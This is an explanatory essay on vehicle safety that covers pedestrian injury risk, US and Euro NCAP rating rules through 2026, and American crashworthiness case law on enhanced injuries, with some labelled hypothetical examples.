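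IIHS's later *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* addresses speed more directly. It reports that a pedestrian's risk of serious injury when hit by a car of median height rises from 9 per cent at 15 mph to 52 per cent at 35 mph. The risk from a pickup of median height is higher and rises more steeply. Reducing impact speed by a few miles per hour should therefore lower the risk more for a pickup than for a car, at speeds where the pickup's risk rises faster. This supports fitting tall vehicles with good pedestrian braking, but it doesn't justify keeping them tall.

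*Another study relates taller vehicle front ends to more pedestrian deaths* reports an estimate by another researcher, Tyndall, that the risk of death rises by 22 per cent for every four inches of added front height. That compounds to about 64 per cent over ten inches, which is higher than the IIHS figure but of the same order. Tyndall also calculated that capping front height at 49.2 inches would save 509 lives a year in the United States, nearly 7 per cent of pedestrian deaths in 2021. The number of lives saved is less certain than the finding that a cap would save lives, because it assumes that drivers of lower vehicles would hit the same people at the same speeds.

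### American ratings and rules in 2026

The United States came late to rating pedestrian protection. NHTSA decided in November 2024 to add the impactor tests to US NCAP for model year 2026, then delayed them by a year. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) explains that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation had asked for the delay, partly because the agency hadn't published its test procedures. Carmakers didn't want to pay for tests they might have to repeat.

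The Alliance also objected that a simple pass or fail would neither help buyers tell good cars from mediocre ones nor encourage gradual improvements. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings had benefits, but replied that check marks had worked before. The share of vehicles with a forward collision warning that met NHTSA's criteria rose from about 6 per cent in 2011 to 92 per cent by 2023. For one form of automatic braking, the share rose from less than 5 per cent in 2017 to more than 80 per cent of 2023 models.

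The numbers support that reply less than they seem to. Twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking anyway, so the check mark may not have caused much of the rise. Also, carmakers can add a sensor to an existing model, but softening a bonnet or lowering its edge may mean redesigning the front of the car.

NHTSA released the first results on 18 September 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria. Manufacturers themselves declare that a model passes, and a model can also be marked "not submitted" on its page. Because manufacturers have little reason to submit a poor design, the 102 passes don't show what share of American vehicles would pass.

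An August 2026 notice proposes a two-year delay to the updated ratings for crashworthiness, for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and for vehicles overall, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). In May, NHTSA (2026) had proposed adding automatic reverse braking with pedestrian avoidance to the technologies it recommends. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency's November proposal to delay FMVSS No. 127 covers automatic braking for both pedestrians and vehicles.

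US NCAP can only inform buyers, but NHTSA has proposed a binding rule, FMVSS No. 228, which would require vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, including large pickups and SUVs, to limit head injuries to pedestrians. It would bring into American law an international regulation that many other countries already apply. Unless NHTSA finalizes the rule, a manufacturer can sell a vehicle in the United States that would fail every impactor test.

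### Whether harm to others is a third dimension

Two American statutes differ on whether crashworthiness includes protecting people outside the vehicle. The consumer information statute limits it to protecting the vehicle's own passengers, while the 1966 safety act refers to protecting the public, which includes pedestrians.

NHTSA's categories have varied too. Its *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* has separate programs for crash avoidance, crashworthiness and vulnerable road users. The third includes both pedestrian braking and the impactor tests, since both concern the protection of people outside the car. NHTSA's September 2026 announcement instead put pedestrian braking under crash avoidance technology, because it works before a collision, and gave the impactor tests, which measure protection during one, their own entry next to the crashworthiness ratings.

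The case for including outsiders in crashworthiness is that the same thing happens to them. A soft bonnet and a padded dashboard both give a head more distance to stop in, and engineers judge both by HIC. Both belong in the vehicle cell of the crash row in Haddon's matrix. Arithmetic supports this view as well, since the injury identity becomes

injuries = exposure × crash rate × (injuries inside per crash + injuries outside per crash)

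Harm to people outside the car is part of the last factor, not a separate factor that multiplies the rest. Avoiding a crash prevents both this harm and harm to the car's occupants.

The argument for a separate dimension is that one part can improve while the other gets worse. In this invented comparison, the two vehicles crash equally often.

| Serious injuries per 1,000 crashes | Vehicle C | Vehicle D |
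|---|---|---|
| Inside the vehicle | 20 | 40 |
| Outside it | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 70 |

A buyer who thinks only of their family should choose C, while a government that counts everyone equally should prefer D. A score for occupants alone would reward C for a design that makes the roads more dangerous. A combined score would favour D, but D's buyer couldn't tell from it that their own risk is twice as high as in C. Unlike the buyer, the pedestrian also hasn't agreed to the risk, because only the buyer chooses the vehicle.

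On balance, it seems better to treat aggressivity as part of what happens in a crash but score it separately. One score may not be enough, because a car's mass matters much less to pedestrians than to people in another car. If a car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h and carries them along, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 37.6 km/h with a 1,200 kg car and 38.8 km/h with a 2,400 kg car, so doubling the mass adds only 3 per cent. A heavy, low saloon can therefore be dangerous to small cars but fairly mild to pedestrians, while a light vehicle with a tall, blunt front can be the reverse.

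## How courts separate a crash from the injuries a defect added

Kahane could show that drivers of cars with better crash-test scores died less often in head-on collisions, but could not show which of the dead drivers a better car would have saved. A court has to answer that kind of question about one injured person, and American judges do so by dividing the injury. The manufacturer is liable for the enhanced injury, the part that a defect added to what the crash would have caused anyway. Whoever caused the crash is liable for at least the rest.

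### From Evans to Larsen

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit its left side, which collapsed and killed him. The wagon had an X-shaped frame without the steel side rails that some rival cars had. His widow sued General Motors over the frame, though she didn't claim it had caused the collision.

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, rejected her claim. Judge Knoch wrote for the majority that a car's intended purpose doesn't include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. He pointed out that General Motors could also foresee that people would drive some of its cars into water, but nobody suggested that it had to fit them with pontoons. He said that requiring cars to be safe in collisions was a matter for the legislature. The case ended before trial, so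 no jury considered whether side rails would have saved Evans.

Knoch had to distinguish an earlier case in which sudden braking threw a passenger against a jagged ashtray. The manufacturer was liable even though the ashtray hadn't caused the braking. Knoch answered that the product in such cases was unfit for its intended use. This distinction is thin, because a jagged ashtray holds ash as well as a smooth one and becomes dangerous only when something throws a person against it.

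Two years later, the Eighth Circuit took the opposite view. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision at its left front corner pushed the steering shaft back into his head. The solid shaft began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres, so it was among the first parts to take the impact. General Motors argued that it had no duty to make a car safer to occupy in a collision.

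Judge Gibson (1968), in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, called this view of a car's intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". Some cars on public roads will inevitably crash, and he cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in a crash that injures or kills someone. One of his sources was an article Haddon co-wrote. Gibson agreed that a manufacturer need not build an accident-proof car or one that floats, but said it must take reasonable care to protect people in the collisions it knows will happen.

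He also answered the argument that safety standards were a matter for the legislature. The Seventh Circuit decided *Evans* in April 1966, five months before the federal safety act took effect. By the time of *Larsen*, Congress had passed the act and expressly specified in it that complying with a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law, the law that judges develop through cases. Federal standards were therefore a minimum, and juries could still find that a car that met them was badly designed.

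Gibson limited the new duty so that a manufacturer whose design didn't cause the accident is liable only for the injury "over and above" what would probably have occurred without the defect. General Motors objected that nobody could work that out. Gibson replied that juries already made similar calculations, for example when they valued a piece of land before and after the government took part of it.

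The trial judge had thrown the case out before hearing the evidence, so Gibson assumed for the sake of argument that the Corvair's steering was defective and sent the case back without deciding whether it was.

Many of the cases that followed reached federal courts because the injured person and the manufacturer came from different states. Federal judges must apply state law in such cases, so where the state's courts hadn't ruled, they had to predict what those courts would do, and they were sometimes wrong. Haase, in *Automobile Crashworthiness*, describes a federal judge who concluded that Maryland would follow *Larsen*, which a Maryland appeals court later rejected. But most courts came to accept *Larsen*. The California Supreme Court rejected the reasoning of *Evans* in 1972 because manufacturers can foresee accidents, and Florida adopted the *Larsen* rule in 1976.

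*Evans* lasted until 1977, when the Seventh Circuit decided *Huff v. White Motor Corp*. Jessee Huff's truck had jackknifed in Indiana, hit a guardrail and then struck an overpass support. Its fuel tank ruptured, and he died of burns nine days later. The judges accepted that they would have to dismiss his widow's claim if they followed *Evans*. They overruled *Evans* because most of the jurisdictions that had adopted it had since abandoned it.

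### Proving what would have happened

The quantity a court needs is a difference:

enhanced injury = harm in the actual crash − harm in the same crash without the defect

Doctors can describe the injuries a person suffered in a crash, but nobody can observe which injuries that person would have suffered without the defect. Engineers can crash another car with a better part, but not with the same person inside. After courts accepted that manufacturers have a duty to make cars reasonably safe in a crash, they began to disagree about who should lose when there is only poor evidence of what the injuries would have been without the defect.

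In March 1970, Benjamin Huddell, a psychiatrist, ran out of petrol on the Delaware Memorial Bridge and stopped in the left lane with his lights flashing. George Levin ran into the back of Huddell's Chevrolet Nova at 50 mph or more, accelerating it to about 32 mph. According to the evidence for Huddell's widow, the back of his head then hit the head restraint at 10 mph. The restraint had a fairly sharp metal edge under soft padding. Huddell's skull fractured and he died the next day, but his neck and internal organs were uninjured. A jury awarded his widow $2,024,700 against General Motors.

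The Third Circuit ordered a new trial in *Huddell v. Levin*. Judge Aldisert (1976) held that the injured side must prove a safer, practicable alternative design, what injuries that design would have left, and from this the extent of the enhanced injury. Huddell's widow had offered other carmakers' head restraints as alternatives. Her experts testified that the crash was survivable with a better restraint, but they didn't explain what "survivable" meant. The jury therefore had no evidence of whether Huddell would have walked away or been paralysed from the neck down.

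Judge Rosenn agreed that there should be a new trial but thought this burden almost impossible to meet. He thought that once the widow had shown that the defect turned a survivable accident into a fatal one, General Motors and Levin should have to divide the damages between them. Courts already did this when several cars hit someone in succession and nobody could tell which collision had caused which injury. Aldisert replied that the widow would still have a remedy because Levin could be liable for all the damages, though she could collect only as much as Levin, the negligent driver, was able to pay.

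The Tenth Circuit rejected the *Huddell* rule in *Fox v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978), reasoning that death is not a divisible injury. The Eighth Circuit, which had decided *Larsen*, later did the same in a case about a Volkswagen Karmann Ghia that left a Minnesota road and rolled over. The passenger door came open, and rescuers found John Mitchell outside the car with a broken spine and a badly damaged arm. Both sides agreed that he had injured his arm outside the car, but they disagreed about whether he had broken his spine inside it as it rolled or outside after being ejected through the faulty door.

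In *Mitchell v. Volkswagenwerk AG*, the jury put Mitchell's losses at $570,000 and assigned $360,000 to Volkswagen and $210,000 to the driver. Judge Lay (1982) found that Volkswagen's share was too small if Mitchell broke his spine outside the car and too large if he broke it inside. He held that paraplegia is an indivisible injury. If the door was a substantial factor in causing it, and nobody could reasonably separate the door's contribution from the driver's, Volkswagen and the driver were each liable for all of it. Mitchell could collect the full amount from either, but only once.

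Lay complained that the *Huddell* rule makes juries try the case of a hypothetical victim. His own rule doesn't entirely avoid this, because the injured person must still show that the defect added something to the injuries the first impact would probably have caused. They must prove that the second term in the formula is smaller than the first, but they don't have to prove the second term's size.

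In a hypothetical crash, a negligent driver with $100,000 of insurance and no other money runs into the back of Maria's stationary car. She breaks her wrist on the steering wheel, then her seat collapses and a spinal injury leaves her paraplegic. The jury finds that the seat was defective and values the wrist injury at $50,000 and the paraplegia at $5 million.

Suppose good evidence shows that she would have had only a sprained neck, worth $50,000, if the seat had been sound. The enhanced injury is then worth $4.95 million under either rule. Now suppose instead that the experts agree the weak seat made her spinal injury worse, but can't say whether a sound seat would have left her with a sprain or with partial paralysis.

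| | *Huddell* rule | *Mitchell* rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sound-seat injury known: manufacturer pays | $4.95 million | $4.95 million |
| Sound-seat injury known: Maria receives | $5.05 million | $5.05 million |
| Sound-seat injury unknown: manufacturer pays | Nothing | $4.95 million |
| Sound-seat injury unknown: Maria receives | $100,000 | $5.05 million |

In the last two rows under *Mitchell*, the manufacturer is liable for the full $5 million in damages for the paraplegia, but half of the driver's insurance goes toward that amount.

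Neither rule makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defect added on average. If 100 people had crashes like Maria's, and a sound seat would have reduced each person's spinal harm from $5 million to an average of $2 million, the weak seats added $300 million. When nobody can say what would have happened in each case, manufacturers pay nothing under *Huddell*. Under *Mitchell* they pay close to $500 million, including close to $200 million for harm the seats didn't cause.

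A practical argument for *Mitchell* is that it gives the manufacturer a reason to crash-test a stronger seat, which the manufacturer can do far more easily than Maria can. Under *Huddell*, a manufacturer benefits if nobody knows how a better design would have performed. But under *Mitchell*, manufacturers could owe enormous damages for crashes so violent that a sound seat would have made little difference. Under either rule, courts could partly guard against this by keeping Aldisert's holding that juries should consider a crash's severity when they decide whether a part is defective at all. A seat belt that fails at 5 mph is probably defective, but a death in a 100 mph crash is weak evidence of a defect.

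The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes summaries of American law, took a position closer to *Mitchell* in 1998. Under section 16 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the injured person must first show that the defect was a substantial factor in increasing the harm. The manufacturer is then liable for the whole harm unless the evidence establishes what harm would have occurred without the defect, in which case it is liable only for the increase. Courts often follow the Restatement but don't have to.

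### The drunk driver and the defective car

Somebody else was at fault in Maria's crash. The question is harder when the driver of the defective car was drunk or speeding, because the manufacturer will want the jury to know it.

Florida has changed its rule on whether juries should weigh the fault of the person who caused the crash against the manufacturer's. In *D'Amario v. Ford Motor Co.* (2001), a passenger was badly injured when a Ford hit a tree and caught fire, and the driver had allegedly been drinking. The Florida Supreme Court held that juries in such cases generally shouldn't make that comparison. In 2011, the legislature reversed this by statute, and juries must now consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident.

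Suppose a passenger's injuries come to $1 million and would have come to $200,000 without a fire. Under *D'Amario*, the manufacturer of a defective fuel system owes the added $800,000. Under the statute, a jury might assign the driver 70 per cent of the fault for that sum, which leaves the manufacturer owing $240,000. The passenger has to get the rest from the driver, who may have no money.

Supporters of *D'Amario* argue that the manufacturer's liability already excludes the $200,000 that the crash alone would have caused, so reducing the remainder because of the driver's fault seems to count that fault twice. They compare the manufacturer to a doctor who botches the treatment of a drunk driver's broken leg. The patient's fault in causing the accident doesn't reduce what the doctor owes. Lay uses a similar comparison in *Mitchell*, though for a different purpose. Carmakers also know that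 drunk people crash, and Gibson wrote in *Larsen* that collisions are foreseeable "with or without fault of the user". Jurors who hear about the drinking may also be so angry with the driver that they pay little attention to the fuel system.

The double-counting argument is weaker than it looks, because the drunk driver also helped cause the extra $800,000 of harm. Without the crash there would have been no fire. Aldisert and Lay, who disagreed about much else, both accepted that a negligent driver can be liable for the whole injury, including the part a defect added. It is odd to hold a driver liable for that part and then leave the driver out when a jury divides responsibility for it.

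Jurors can also err by considering only the injury. The first *Huddell* jury found that Levin's negligence was not a substantial cause of Huddell's death, although Levin had driven into a stationary car at 50 mph or more. Aldisert blamed confusing questions. The jurors had heard that the crash was survivable with a better head restraint, and they seem to have inferred that the restraint alone had caused his death.

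Courts should treat evidence of speed and alcohol differently. The car's speed determines how much energy the crash involved, so a jury needs to know it to judge whether the fuel tank should have held. The driver's blood alcohol doesn't change the load on the tank and matters only for dividing responsibility for the damages. The argument for reducing the award is much stronger if the injured person is the drunk driver than if it is the passenger.

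### When the missing part would have prevented the crash

If a car's brakes fail and it hits a tree, courts usually don't have to separate the injuries the defect caused from the rest. With working brakes there would have been no crash, so all of the injury results from the defect. It is also more natural to consider the driver's fault here than in a crashworthiness case, because the driver and the brakes both contributed to the same crash. The difficult question is whether the crash would still have happened without the defect.

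Early claims that a sound car should have been better at avoiding crashes fared poorly in court. In the Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), the injured person argued that General Motors shouldn't have sold a car that could go so fast. The court called safety standards "a legislative problem", as it had in *Evans*, and held that the company didn't have to guard against a wantonly negligent driver.

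Lawsuits over missing automatic emergency braking (AEB) raise the issue again. *Varela v. FCA US* (2022) arose after a 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokee without AEB rear-ended a car and killed a young girl. FCA, the manufacturer, argued that federal regulators had chosen to leave AEB to voluntary action and that lawsuits under state law would interfere with that policy. The Arizona Supreme Court ruled that federal law didn't block the claim and let the case go ahead, but it didn't decide whether a car without AEB is defective.

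Even a successful claimant may face the problem from *Huddell*. AEB sometimes only slows a car before an impact, so the claimant might be able to prove only that the crash would have been milder with it. They would then need evidence of what injuries the slower impact would have caused, just as Huddell's widow needed evidence about a better head restraint.

A jury in Miami heard a claim that a system the car did have was badly designed. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. He hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

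Carscoops reports that Tesla blamed McGee alone and argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jurors decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. McGee had already settled with the claimants.

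The jury here divided responsibility for the whole harm rather than separating the crash from an enhanced injury, because the claim was that Autopilot had contributed to the crash itself. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The total of $42.6 million is Tesla's 33 per cent share of losses of about $129 million. The remaining $200 million of the verdict was punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone.

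Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, filed a brief the same day, described in its *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The group argues against making manufacturers adopt features that aren't standard in the industry, which would also help a carmaker sued over missing AEB. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

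### Verdicts as evidence about cars

Court cases can provide detail that road statistics lack. A police database would probably have recorded little more about the crash in *Huddell* than a rear impact and a driver's death, but experts for both sides examined the car closely. The metal of the head restraint wasn't bent, but the frame above the rear window, made of the same metal, had a dent three inches wide and a quarter of an inch deep. The dent matched one made by a dummy's skull in rear-impact tests. This suggests that Huddell's head may have hit the frame rather than the restraint.

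The jury nevertheless found that his head had hit the restraint. Aldisert wrote that he felt "distinct uneasiness" about that finding, but appeals judges have very little power to reconsider a jury's findings of fact. A verdict therefore shows what one group of jurors thought more likely than not after hearing the experts each side chose.

A verdict doesn't always show whether the jury thought the vehicle was safe. In *Wooten v. White Trucks* (1975), the manufacturer's engineers testified that its cabs were as safe as any of their type, and the manufacturer also argued that the injured person had knowingly accepted the risk. The jury found for the manufacturer without saying why. Cases that settle before trial reveal even less about whether the vehicle was safe.

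Juries also see a design only in the crash where it did badly. Suppose a stiffer seat would prevent 10 serious injuries a year in violent rear impacts but cause 15 in milder ones. The softer seat would be better overall, but the 10 people hurt in it could each argue, correctly, that a stiffer seat would have protected them. If the manufacturer stiffened the seat, 15 others could bring the opposite claim. Each jury might decide its own case correctly, but no design would satisfy all of them.

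The same problem limits what the Miami verdict can show about Autopilot. A driver-assistance system might prevent 100 crashes and cause 20 by making drivers inattentive. People hurt in the 20 crashes can sue, but nobody knows who would have been in the 100 it prevented. The manufacturer might still deserve to lose those lawsuits if it could cheaply have kept drivers watching the road. But a trial about one crash doesn't produce the crash rates needed to tell whether the system prevents more crashes than it causes.

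## How Euro NCAP combines protection and avoidance in one rating

Crash tests and track tests produce dozens of results for each car, and few buyers will read them all, so Euro NCAP condenses its results into a single rating of up to five stars. To do that, it has to decide whether good protection can make up for poor avoidance, or the reverse, and if so, how.

### From three ratings to one

Before 2009, Euro NCAP gave each car separate stars for protecting adults, children and pedestrians. In *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP*, its secretary general, van Ratingen (2008), explained why it wanted to replace them. So many cars protected adults well that the adult stars hardly distinguished between cars any more. The good adult results also hid slower progress on pedestrian protection, and none of the stars reflected ESC or other driver assistance.

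The new scheme gave each car a percentage in four areas and combined them in a weighted average:

overall = 0.5 × adults + 0.2 × children + 0.2 × pedestrians + 0.1 × driver assistance

Driver assistance at first held only seven points: three for seat belt reminders, three for ESC and one for speed limiters. Belt reminders don't prevent crashes, so only four of the seven points were for equipment that does. Because driver assistance counted for a tenth of the average, that equipment made up just under 6 per cent of it.

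Van Ratingen attributed the low weight partly to the small number of systems in that area and partly to the lack of a test for how well ESC worked. A car earned the ESC points by having ESC. Euro NCAP also considered weighting all four areas equally, which would have avoided arguments that might be called subjective. It chose 50, 20, 20 and 10 after looking at how each option would affect the ratings in the first few years.

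A car also needed a minimum score in every area. These are the requirements for five stars, first as van Ratingen planned them and then as they stood in Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2021).

| Year | Weighted average | Adults | Children | Pedestrians | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 70% | 75% | 70% | 25% | 60% |
| 2010 | 75% | 80% | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 2012 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
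| 2023–24 | No separate limit | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

The minimum scores could matter more than the weights. Five stars required 60 per cent of the driver assistance points, and a car without ESC could score at most four of the seven, or 57 per cent. So no car could get five stars without ESC, even though it contributed only about 4 per cent of the average.

The pedestrian minimum had a similar effect. In 2009 the Chevrolet Cruze scored 96 per cent for adults but only 34 per cent for pedestrians, according to Euro NCAP's review of the year (2010). Its weighted average of about 79 per cent was well above the limit and its pedestrian score also passed, but the same scores would have earned four stars a year later.

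By 2020, Euro NCAP had shifted the weights to 40 per cent for adults and 20 per cent for each of the other areas. But by the 2023 edition of the rules, the minimums alone determined the stars, and Euro NCAP used the weighted average only to rank the best cars of the year.

Van Ratingen also calculated how 60 cars that already had five stars for adult protection would score under the new rules. Eighteen would have kept five stars in 2009, four in 2010 and none in 2012. He had to estimate some of the data, including which cars had ESC, but the decline is clear enough to show that a star rating means little without its year.

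### The Renault Zoe and the Dacia Spring

In December 2021, Euro NCAP gave no stars to the Renault Zoe, an electric hatchback that had earned five in 2013. It gave one star to the Dacia Spring, a cheaper electric car from the same group. The Zoe scored 43 per cent for adults, 52 for children, 41 for pedestrians and cyclists, and 14 for driver assistance, according to CarExpert's *Renault Group accused of ignoring safety in electric hatches* (2021).

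The four scores, unlike the zero-star rating, show whether the Zoe protected people badly in a crash or lacked the equipment to avoid one. In 2023 and 2024, one star required at least 40 per cent for adults and for children, and 30 per cent in the other two areas. These minimums are a rough guide, since they may differ from the ones in force when Euro NCAP tested the car. By these minimums, the 14 per cent for driver assistance would have ruled out any star, even if the crash protection had been perfect. With perfect driver assistance and no other changes, the Zoe would have earned one star, because two stars required 50 per cent for adults.

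The weak protection was partly due to missing equipment. Renault replaced the older Zoe's side airbag, which protected the head and chest, with one that protects only the chest, according to Euro NCAP's *Renault Laguna’s Legacy Ruined as ZOE and Spring Debase Electric Car Safety* (2021). The missing head airbag and missing AEB are both equipment gaps, but the first leads to more injuries per crash and the second to more crashes.

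The Spring did badly on both protection and avoidance. In frontal crash tests, Euro NCAP found a high risk of life-threatening injury to the driver's chest and a rear passenger's head. It also called the car's crash avoidance technology poor.

Renault responded that the standards keep getting stricter. It said Euro NCAP had changed its rules five times since 2013, and that a car with the same equipment can lose up to two stars each time (quoted in Honest John's *Renault Zoe given zero-star rating in latest Euro NCAP test*, 2021). This is plausible, since about a third of the five-star cars in van Ratingen's calculation would have lost at least two stars in 2009. But stricter rules only explain why an unchanged car would lose stars, and Renault had changed the Zoe's airbag for the worse.

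Renault also said that the updated Zoe had emergency braking with pedestrian and cyclist detection, as well as lane keeping. Euro NCAP had complained that neither car offered any appreciable active safety as standard. Both statements can be true if buyers had to pay extra for the equipment.

Euro NCAP quoted Dacia's claim from a few months earlier that the company was always improving safety for the people on board. The changing rules are a weaker excuse for the Spring than for the Zoe, because Dacia was selling the Spring as a brand new car, although its design came from a model already on sale in India and Brazil.

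### Four stages of 100 points

In 2026, Euro NCAP replaced its 2009 scheme with one that has four stages. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues trace the idea to Haddon in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. The table gives the points and limits from version 10.1 of Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026).

| Stage | What earns the 100 points | Five stars in 2026 | In 2027 | After 2027 |
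|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Monitoring occupants 30, keeping the driver engaged 30, assistance such as speed control 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash Avoidance | Frontal collisions 60, leaving the lane 20, low-speed collisions 20 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | Frontal impact 40, side impact 35, rear impact 5, pedestrians and cyclists 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-Crash Safety | Information for rescuers 40, emergency calls and braking after a crash 25, getting people out 35 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

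Each star below five lowers every limit by 10 points, so a car needs 50, 60, 70 and 70 for four stars in 2026. The stage in which a car does worst relative to its limits determines its stars, which Euro NCAP calls the worst score principle.

The stages follow the order of events in a crash, so they don't separate avoidance from protection perfectly. Safe Driving includes 10 points for detecting whether people wear their seat belts, although wearing one matters only in a crash. Post-Crash Safety includes 5 points for brakes that come on after a first impact, which can prevent a second one.

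Three further rules modify the worst-score principle. The first lets a car move up to 5 surplus points to a neighbouring stage to reach a higher star level, but only among the first three stages. Points can therefore move between Crash Avoidance and either Safe Driving or Crash Protection, but not between Safe Driving and Crash Protection. Euro NCAP introduced the rule mainly to make the rating more stable, and also because technologies in neighbouring stages can address similar crashes, as AEB and airbags do.

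Under the second rule, a car that would otherwise earn five stars gets four if any listed part of a dummy's body has a red result, the worst colour. For occupants, the list covers the head, neck, chest and abdomen, plus the driver's pelvis in side impacts, but not the legs. For pedestrians and cyclists, the rule applies only if every test point for a body region is red.

The third rule connects braking for pedestrians and cyclists with the impactor tests. A car can earn the 20 points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists only if it has at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting them in an impact. For example, a car that would otherwise score 80 for Crash Avoidance, including all 20 points for avoiding these collisions, drops to 60 if it has only 9 points for impact protection. Even with 5 moved points, it would still be below the 70 it needs for five stars.

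This rule exists because the two kinds of protection work better together. If a car brakes from 50 km/h to 30 km/h before it hits someone, the person's head strikes the bonnet with 64 per cent less energy, and a soft bonnet can absorb much of what remains. The rule works in only one direction, so a car with a soft bonnet keeps its impact points even if it can't brake for pedestrians at all.

### Two cars under the 2026 limits

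The two cars below are invented, and neither has a red result. The average uses weights of 20, 20, 50 and 10 per cent for the stages in order. Euro NCAP applies these weights only when it ranks the best cars in each class at the end of the year.

| | Car E | Car F |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 62 | 95 |
| Crash Avoidance | 68 | 95 |
| Crash Protection | 86 | 62 |
| Post-Crash Safety | 82 | 95 |
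| Weighted average | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| Stars in 2026 | Five | Three |

Car E is 2 points short in Crash Avoidance. It has 2 to spare in Safe Driving and 6 in Crash Protection, so it can move 2 from either and earn five stars. Car F has plenty of surplus points, but it can move only 5 of them into Crash Protection. That brings it to 67, which is 3 short of the 70 required for four stars.

The average puts Car F slightly ahead, even though protection counts for half of it. If stars depended on the average, Renault or any other manufacturer could make up for a weak cabin with good sensors. Weaker protection matters less in a car that hardly ever crashes, but the points don't measure crash rates. Nobody can conclude from Crash Avoidance scores of 95 and 68, for example, that the first car has half as many crashes as the second. Good sensors are also little help when another driver hits the car.

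With the same scores, Car E would earn only four stars in 2027, because its 62 for Safe Driving would then be too low for five. After 2027 it would earn three, the same as Car F, although it would protect people in a crash just as well as before.

### The first results

The first results under the new rules came out in July 2026. The table shows some of the cars from the July, September and November rounds. The figures come from Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), a September release by Euro NCAP (2026) and Virgilio's *Euro NCAP, pioggia di 5 stelle per la sicurezza* (2026).

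| Car | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeekr 7GT | 79 | 89 | 93 | 95 | 5 |
| Mercedes-Benz GLE | 74 | 87 | 90 | 92 | 5 |
| Škoda Peaq | 65 | 78 | 94 | 92 | 5 |
| Geely E2 | 79 | 72 | 86 | 95 | 5 |
| Kia Seltos | 67 | 71 | 84 | 90 | 5 |
| Cupra Raval, standard | 58 | 66 | 91 | 95 | 4 |
| Cupra Raval with Safety Pack | 72 | 77 | 91 | 95 | 5 |
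| Nissan Leaf | 59 | 58 | 78 | 85 | 4 |

The Raval has two ratings because Euro NCAP bases the main one on standard equipment and can add a second for an optional package. The package adds 14 points for Safe Driving and 11 for Crash Avoidance, but doesn't change how well the car protects people in a crash. The standard car is 2 points short of five stars in Safe Driving and 4 short in Crash Avoidance. It has 11 points to spare in Crash Protection, but under Euro NCAP's strict rules for exchanging points, none of them can count towards Safe Driving.

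The Leaf seems to have benefited from the exchange. Its Crash Avoidance score of 58 is 2 points below the minimum for four stars, and it could take those 2 points from either neighbouring score. TecnoAndroid's *Skoda Peaq, cinque stelle Euro NCAP e record nei crash test 2026* attributes the low score to the car's lack of standard front-corner radars, which made it worse at detecting vehicles approaching from the side at junctions.

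Of the sixteen cars in these three rounds, fourteen earned five stars with standard equipment, and the Raval's optional rating brings the number of five-star results to fifteen. Across those fifteen, Crash Protection scores range from 84 to 94, Crash Avoidance from 71 to 89, and Safe Driving from 62 to 79. The five-star cars therefore differ mostly in how well they prevent crashes.

Only five of the fifteen would still earn five stars under the 2027 limits: the GLE, the 7GT, the BMW iX3, the BMW X5 and the Raval with its package. (Virgilio describes the GLE as the first car of the year to meet those limits, but the iX3 and the 7GT had already done so in July.) Under the limits after 2027, only the 7GT would, and only if a point moved from Crash Avoidance to Safe Driving. The rising limits are meant to make manufacturers improve their software, and they probably will before then. Five stars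 in 2026 is much easier to achieve than the 80 per cent in every stage that Euro NCAP is aiming for.

### One rating or several

The obvious argument for a single rating is that it is simple. Van Ratingen called it the clearest advice for buyers, and a buyer who looks only at the stars at least avoids cars with a serious weakness in any stage. With separate ratings, a manufacturer can advertise the best one and omit the others. Under the worst-score rule, it has to improve whatever its car does worst to raise the rating.

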